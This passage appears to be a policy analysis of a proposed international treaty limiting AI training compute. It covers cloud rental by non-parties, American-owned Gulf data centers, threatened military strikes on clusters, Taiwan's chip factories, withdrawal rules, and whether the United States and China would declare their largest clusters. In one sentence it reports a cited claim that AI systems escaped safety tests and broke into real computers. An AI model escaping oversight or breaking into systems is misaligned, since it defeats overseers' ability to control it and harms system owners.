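A treaty might do better than the present controls because China would be enforcing the ban instead of evading it, so a non-party that Nvidia refused to supply could not turn to Huawei. Governments would also have to stop using chip sales as a bargaining tool. When President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats were pressing him over the controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If the United States or China could trade away the ban for a concession on something else, non-parties would have reason to wait for a better offer.

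### Renting chips inside a party

A state outside the treaty can use a large cluster without owning the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many clusters are available through the cloud.

The Scher draft would let non-parties rent computing from parties. If Brazil stayed outside the treaty and a Brazilian company rented 10,000 H100s in Texas, the United States would have declared the chips, and inspectors could check that the company was not training a forbidden model. A training limit would be much easier to enforce this way than if the same chips were in an undeclared building in Brazil.

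But renting also reduces the incentive to join, because a non-party would get much of the benefit of AI without accepting any duties at home. A non-party might also use rented models to look for better training methods. The draft bans parties from assisting such research, and Scher and colleagues intend this to cover a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. A researcher in a non-party who used no rented chips would be outside the ban.

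Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could, if necessary, ban non-parties from renting chips or even from using AI models over the internet. The United States imposed a narrower ban in November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

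A complete ban on cloud services for non-parties would be a mistake at the start of a treaty because it would give those countries a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips, which inspectors could not see. The parties would do better to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers, and to cut off a country only if it began building large clusters of its own.

### An American data center in the Gulf

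The hardest commercial case is a data center that an American company owns in a state outside the treaty. Such sites could become very large. In May 2025, work began in Abu Dhabi on a one-gigawatt data center, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners. At 1 MW per 1,000 H100s, the first phase could power a million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes and 10²⁷ in 12 days.

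Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100s in a Gulf state. The draft makes each party responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction" but doesn't specify whether this includes property its companies own abroad. A government can generally regulate its own companies' conduct in other countries, but it needs the host's consent to send officials to inspect a site there. Its authority is weaker if the owner is a local subsidiary or a joint venture like the one in Abu Dhabi.

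| | Gulf state joins | Gulf state stays out but allows inspections | Gulf state stays out and refuses inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the cluster | The Gulf state | The United States, by special agreement | The United States, from company records |
| Who can check it | Treaty inspectors | Treaty inspectors, at this site only | Nobody on site |
| New chips | Normally approved | Only with an exception | Normally refused |
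| Existing chips | Stay under monitoring | Stay under monitoring | The United States orders the company to remove them or switch them off |

The middle option is legally possible because the Vienna Convention lets a non-party accept a particular duty in writing. The Gulf state could admit inspectors to one data center without joining the treaty or opening its other buildings. The parties should probably accept this for existing sites, but if they offered new chips on the same terms, few countries would have a reason to join.

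If the Gulf state refused, the United States could threaten to punish the company, but the Gulf state could stop the company from shipping the chips home and could also seize the site. It could then break the Scher draft's limit within hours, long before sanctions had any effect. The United States would therefore need safeguards in place before the chips were exported, such as hardware that stopped working without regular permission.

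American policy toward the United Arab Emirates shows that access to chips can be a powerful reward. In July 2026, the United States cleared the Emirates to buy large numbers of advanced AI chips after they had helped in the Iran war, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). That reward was for military help, whereas a treaty would need to make inspections a condition of such sales, even for allies.

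The war has also made Gulf sites harder to inspect. The Emirates are revising the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus because of the war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Dispersal is sensible protection against missiles, but the Scher draft requires clusters to be consolidated.

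### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the Scher draft lets a party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to develop superintelligence. The party may carry out cyberattacks, seize clusters or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

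A party that takes action must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for overthrowing a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, though the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

A state outside the treaty could become a target well before it came close to building superintelligence. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission is trying to build it. A state that trained a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 (3.3×10²⁴ FLOP) could therefore become a target, even though it had never agreed to the limit.

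Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally, while others also accept self-defence against an imminent attack when there is no time for any other response. A UN panel took the second view in 2004 but said that a state facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. The US government had claimed a broader right in 2002, arguing that weapons of mass destruction made it too dangerous to wait until an attack was clearly imminent.

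A training run is not an armed attack, and the country running it may not intend to harm anyone. Defenders of Article XII can reply that self-defence may be impossible once a superintelligence exists. This is a serious moral argument if they are right about the danger, but their prediction is disputed, and a law that accepted the argument would let governments bomb each other based on forecasts.

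Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after bombing an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite more recent precedents, including the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. These precedents show that governments take such actions, but not that the law permits them.

The agreement could not settle this dispute by itself. Parties can promise not to retaliate against each other, but they can't waive a non-party's right not to be attacked. If the agreement conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Security Council approval would give a strike a much firmer legal basis.

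Scher and colleagues say they made the threat explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement and a written rule can limit misuse. A clear threat could discourage a government from building a large, visible cluster, but it could also encourage a determined government to build smaller, better-protected ones, as the United Arab Emirates is doing for other reasons.

### Taiwan

Taiwan could not easily join the treaty, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. But Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so if its factories stayed outside the monitoring system, new chips could reach non-parties without anyone else counting them.

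Scher and colleagues suggest as a model Taiwan's nuclear inspection arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, which dates from the early 1970s. The government in Taipei had ratified the NPT before the United Nations and the IAEA recognised Beijing as the government of China, and the agency kept inspecting Taiwan's reactors afterwards. A similar arrangement for chips would not require any party to recognise Taiwan as a state.

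The nuclear arrangement shows that inspections can survive a dispute over sovereignty, but they did not stop Taiwan from working secretly towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States ended the programme in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. It could do so because Taiwan depended on American protection.

A chip arrangement would also be more intrusive. The IAEA sends its own staff to Taiwan, whereas the Scher draft relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese officials entry to factories that hold its most valuable trade secrets. Beijing might object to any text that treated Taiwan as a separate member. A reasonable compromise would be to use inspectors from the CTB's own staff, chosen from other countries. China would also benefit from keeping the factories running.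 Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy.

### A state that withdraws

Under Article XV of the Scher draft, a state may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, and its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment must be surrendered or disabled. After leaving, it would be a non-party, so other states would refuse to sell it chips and could use Article XII against it.

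North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how such rules can fail. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It kept its nuclear facilities and tested a weapon in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these did not stop the programme.

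A longer notice period would help only if the state cooperated. A government that wanted to leave to train a forbidden model would be unlikely to destroy its chips first. It could expel the inspectors on the day it gave notice, and with 100,000 H100s it could repeat Grok 4's training run in two months, with ten months of the notice period left. If the United States or China gave notice, it would also keep its veto on the council for the year and could block the plan for removing its own clusters.

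Scher and colleagues mention three stronger safeguards that are not in their draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or parties could put important clusters in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

The switch would work fastest, but it would also let a rival shut down hospitals, banks and armed forces that depended on AI. Placing clusters abroad would make them depend on the host's honesty and safety, as the Gulf case shows. Requiring regular approval from several countries seems the least dangerous option, because it can be designed so that no single rival could stop the chips. It would still require hardware that a government could not tamper with, and it would do nothing about older chips.

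### Fairness to states without chips

A country with few AI chips could object that the treaty would keep it that way. It would have to accept rules that two rich powers had written or lose access to advanced chips. If it instead built its own cluster, those powers could threaten to bomb it.

Supporters can reply that refusing to sell is different from imposing a treaty, since no state has a general right to buy another's most advanced technology. The two powers would also give up the most, because they are closest to building the models the treaty would ban. And if superintelligence could kill everyone, people in countries without chips would gain as much from the ban as anyone else.

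These replies are persuasive about training but weaker about the ordinary use of AI. If the council used its power to cap chip production, the cap would allow only replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion. If each country replaced its existing chips, the United States would keep roughly 72% of the world's capacity. A poorer country that had done nothing wrong would have little chance of catching up, even for uses everyone considered safe.

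In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, countries would pool computing resources so that they didn't each need a complete AI programme. The September draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, allows voluntary contributions to help members use safe AI. Neither draft guarantees any country a particular amount of computing.

Negotiators could answer much of the objection by reserving part of each year's chip production for parties that have few chips, and by guaranteeing them cheap access to declared clusters elsewhere. The two powers would lose some of their lead in using AI, but the training limit would not weaken, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they were. The offer would also make joining more attractive than any threat under Article XII could.

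## Whether the United States and China would declare their largest clusters

The United States and China hold more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a register would be of little use without them. Neither government has publicly offered to declare its clusters. Before either did, its leaders would have to believe that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, that they would gain more from the other side's declaration than they would lose by making their own, and that cheating would be detected. They would also have to be able to make their own companies report.

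A rough calculation shows how these conditions affect each other:

value of declaring = (1 − q) × value of a working limit − q × loss if the rival secretly breaks it − cost of exposure

Here q is the chance that the rival cheats without anyone noticing. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Government | Value of a working limit | Loss if the rival cheats | Cost of exposure | Declares if q is below |
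|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI, little to hide | 100 | 400 | 20 | 16% |
| Half as worried | 50 | 400 | 20 | 7% |
| Worried, but with more to hide | 100 | 400 | 60 | 8% |
| Half as worried, with more to hide | 50 | 400 | 60 | Never |

The government in the last row would refuse even if inspectors caught every violation. Better verification can help persuade a government only if it is already worried. A state's control over its companies matters mainly through its effect on q, because a state that cannot make its companies report gives its rival more reason to expect hidden clusters.

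### What each government is afraid of

American officials mostly describe the danger of AI as losing to China. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The same month, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

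Bessent's tone was different in a November speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the need to manage new risks would grow as the technology advanced. So the administration accepts that some dangers are shared, but it has not said that any of them would justify limiting American training.

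China's public statements are more welcoming but no more specific. In May, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on AI's development and governance, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). The ministry has presented China's plans for a world AI organisation as a way to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, China Daily reports. Neither aim implies support for a cap on training.

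### What governments signed in 2026

The United States and China did not sign the proposal closest to a treaty body, the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Dutch government published on 22 September. Nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, including the German chancellor and the Canadian prime minister, as did the European Commission (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed ability thresholds.

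China's main project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding members include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

The United States has built its own group, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. On 15 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, hostile control and disruption, and they name unauthorised exposure of data as a threat.

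| Text | United States | China | Nearest thing to a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September | No | No | A possible body to verify compliance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | No | Yes | Nothing reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | Yes | No | A shared framework for identifying critical infrastructure |
| US-China dialogue, September | Yes | Yes | A channel for reporting incidents |

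None of the published accounts of these agreements mentions declaring computing sites. The framework in the San Francisco Declaration might lead the partners to share information about important data centers, but the purpose would be to protect those sites from rivals such as China. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

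Direct talks have moved faster than these larger projects. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting is planned in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Beijing visit led to an agreement to hold government talks on AI. In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define the incidents that the new channel is for.

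Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But neither government has explained how the promise on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a promise is easier to make than a declaration of data centers, because nobody can check the promise, while satellite images can expose a false declaration within days.

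### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% to 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 10% to 15%, which gives the United States five to seven times as much as China. By contrast, the United States and Russia had nearly equal arsenals when they exchanged missile data under New START.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips received since 2022 (H100-equivalents) | About 14.5 million | About 2 million |
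| One very large site | Colossus 2, about 1.4 million | Horinger, about 100,000 |
| Time for that site to repeat Grok 4's training | 4 days | 59 days |

The first row applies Epoch AI's shares to the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and the last row uses the same assumptions as earlier tables. The Chinese total is less certain than the US total, mainly because of smuggled chips. If the rest of the estimate is right, China could have between 1.7 million and 3 million H100-equivalents under Epoch AI's range for smuggling, or 8% to 15% of the world total. The difference is enough computing power to repeat Grok 4's training in under five days.

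The US lead may also be growing, because Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that China depends heavily on the chips it can buy or smuggle.

### What each would give away

Most of the largest American sites are already public, so an American list would reveal few new ones. It would still confirm how many chips each site held and how the operator had linked them. The combined entries would show the exact size of the American lead and reveal where companies had exaggerated their capacity or kept it quiet.

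China would reveal much more than the United States by declaring its clusters. Its total would show how many chips smugglers had delivered, and the chip types would show how many Huawei had made. Disclosing either number could hurt China. A large smuggled stock would give Washington evidence for stricter export controls. High domestic output could lead to tighter restrictions on chip-making equipment, while low output would show how much the existing restrictions were already limiting production.

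The two countries would also want different things from an agreement. The United States would learn more from an exchange of lists, because it knows less about China's clusters than China can read about American ones. China would gain more from a limit on training, because a limit would stop the United States from using its extra hardware to pull further ahead. A register without a limit would therefore be a poor deal for China, while the United States would have little to gain from a limit with weak reporting. An agreement would probably have to include both a register and a limit from the start, or offer China something else in return for its openness, such as access to more chips.

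That last option is plausible. According to Guancha, the Trump administration was already making a rare exception to its export controls in June for one Nvidia chip, the H200. But officials later tightened the rules again, just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Whether exposed sites keep the peace

Both governments would also have to consider the risk that a register would help an enemy choose targets. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang presented this risk as a reason to expose clusters. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

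Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state seemed close to dominating the world with AI, a rival would have good reason to sabotage the project, because it would otherwise face either permanent defeat or an AI that nobody controlled. The rival could use spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles against the data centers. Since large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect, the leading state would know that its attempt was likely to fail, and would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers.

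If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about deterrence, a register would make both countries safer by showing each that the other has left its largest sites open to attack. The register would need to list only those sites, and deterrence would not require inspectors inside them. They also suggest building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The weak point in threatening to strike clusters is knowing when to do it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. A government that attacked too early would start a war with a nuclear power over a commercial model, while one that waited for certainty might act too late. A list of sites doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't show what the chips are doing.

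The largest clusters may also not stay vulnerable. A government that took the threat seriously could spread its chips among smaller, hardened buildings, as the United Arab Emirates is doing because of Iranian attacks. The argument works best if both powers have agreed not to spread out their chips, which is close to the Scher draft's rule on gathering chips into declared facilities. It is a reasonable answer to officials who think that listing a huge, already famous site would make it unsafe. But an owner who declares a site that a rival has not yet found still gives up real protection.

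### Whether each would expect to catch the other

China could check American declarations more easily than the United States could check Chinese ones. American companies publish their spending, their employees talk to reporters, and Congress holds hearings on data centers. A large undeclared project could still exist, but many people would have to keep quiet about it. China would be more concerned about clusters in other countries. American companies could place chips with partners in the Gulf, Japan or Britain, and those chips might not appear in an American register. Beijing would probably insist that the main Pax Silica members declare their clusters too.

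The United States has better satellites and intelligence than any public researcher, but China's controlled press and fewer public company records would make its register harder to check. The United States also already deeply distrusts China. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials who believe this will expect China to use any inspection to steal technology, and will treat any gap in its register as evidence of cheating.

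Each government could be somewhat confident of finding a cluster big enough to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster that could break it might be far too small to find, so neither government could have that confidence.

### Whether each could bind its companies

The Chinese government could order its large companies to report their clusters quickly, and it already holds records of their building projects. Owners of smuggled chips would be harder to get declarations from, because local officials may have supported the purchases and a company that admitted to them could lose its American suppliers. Foreign governments might also doubt whether Beijing wanted a complete declaration.

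The United States would find it harder than China to make companies report their clusters. Congress would first have to pass a law requiring the reports, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. A small group of companies owns most of the chips and would have the money and motive to resist. American companies' reports would be more believable than Chinese ones, though, because courts, shareholders and journalists could expose false claims.

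A short list would avoid much of this difficulty. American officials could compile the addresses of the ten largest sites from public records in an afternoon, and exchanging lists informally with China would not need a Senate vote.

| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk serious enough for a limit | Not yet, and fears losing the race more | No public sign of it |
| Gains more than it loses | From the lists, yes; from a limit, only if it fears AI more than China | From a limit, probably; from the lists alone, no |
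| Expects to catch cheating | Only for large clusters | Only for large clusters, and only if US partners declare too |
| Can bind its companies | Needs new law | Largely, except for owners of smuggled chips |

### The case that they will refuse

American officials' statements give sceptics reason to doubt that the United States would declare its largest clusters. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports talks with China but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Giving an international body a list of American data centers would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

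There is also a strategic objection that a limit would hurt the leading country most. Bessent has argued that China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead. If that is true, each concession that narrows the gap weakens the American position in the next round of talks, and Washington should keep building.

China also has weak incentives to declare its clusters in the near term. Its declaration would give the United States a full account of its weaknesses while the United States was still tightening export controls, and Congress would be free to use that information to write the next restrictions. China has little experience with such exchanges, having broken off nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting.

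Diplomacy between the two countries in 2026 has been friendly but has produced little of substance. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the September summit left technology competition unresolved, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the channels announced in May as having "uncertain promise". A register would require the two countries to open strategic assets to inspection, a larger commitment than using a hotline to warn each other about accidents. The two leaders have agreed to use the word "superintelligence" but have not yet settled what they mean by it.

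### The case that they could agree

Advocates reply that all of this assumes the race has a winner, and that the United States would gain nothing from building a superintelligence first if it escaped human control. An American government that came to believe this would see its lead as a danger, and the first term in the calculation above would become much larger. The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* cites recent cases in which AI systems escaped safety tests and broke into real computers. A more serious incident could change the American and Chinese governments' views faster than any negotiation.

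Positions have shifted a little. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but agreed to minimum ones in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". These are small signs, though the two leaders also met more often that year than ever before.

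Advocates also think that sceptics exaggerate the harm openness would do. The largest American sites are public, and American intelligence presumably knows where the largest Chinese ones are. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were even as they prepared for nuclear war. Advocates also argue that the American lead gives the United States more leverage in a negotiation now than it would after China had built a stronger chip industry.

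The advocates' case is weak on timing. It depends on leaders becoming much more afraid of AI before one side gains a decisive advantage. The sceptics argue more convincingly that both governments would refuse a full register today. Their case is weaker for the largest sites, where the information has already leaked and a declaration would do less harm than they suppose.

### Steps that could come first

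The two governments could start with exchanges that reveal less than a register would. Scher and colleagues include some of these in the early stages of their plan.

One option would be advance notice of large training runs, sent through the new incident channel. A notice could give the expected FLOP and the starting date without an address. If it also gave the duration, a rival could estimate the size of the cluster. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting 90 days, for example, would need about 130,000 H100-equivalents. A cautious government could leave out the duration. China has given similar notice in a more sensitive field. In September 2024, it told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test in the Pacific, though no treaty required it to.

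The two countries could also privately exchange lists of their own ten largest AI sites. Each could check the other's list by satellite, without sending inspectors. China might find it easier to declare each site's electric power than its chips, because power figures would not reveal how many chips were smuggled or how many came from Huawei. But power would be a less accurate measure of computing capacity, since Chinese chips have generally needed more power for the same work.

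The governments could also exchange national totals as broad ranges, such as 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, which would not give an enemy a target. In the meantime, their experts could agree on how to count different kinds of chips. Each country could let the other's engineers test monitoring equipment at one ordinary commercial data center that holds nothing secret.

| Step | What the other side learns | Who reveals more |
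|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Pace and size of frontier projects | United States |
| List of the ten largest sites | Locations and rough capacity | China |
| National totals in broad bands | Size of the gap | China |
| Shared counting rules | Almost nothing | Neither |
| Trial at one commercial site | How well the monitoring works | About equal |

These measures would test whether each side told the truth about something the other could check, though none would enforce a limit or expose a hidden cluster. If China listed ten sites and American satellites found an eleventh larger than any of them, Washington would have reason to distrust China's declarations before relying on a treaty.

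The best opening offer would combine two of the steps, the notices and the list of sites. The United States probably carries out more of the largest training runs, so it would reveal more through notices, while China would reveal more through a list of sites. Each government would therefore get information it could not easily find out for itself. Both steps would also fit within the existing dialogue, without the international body that Kratsios has ruled out.
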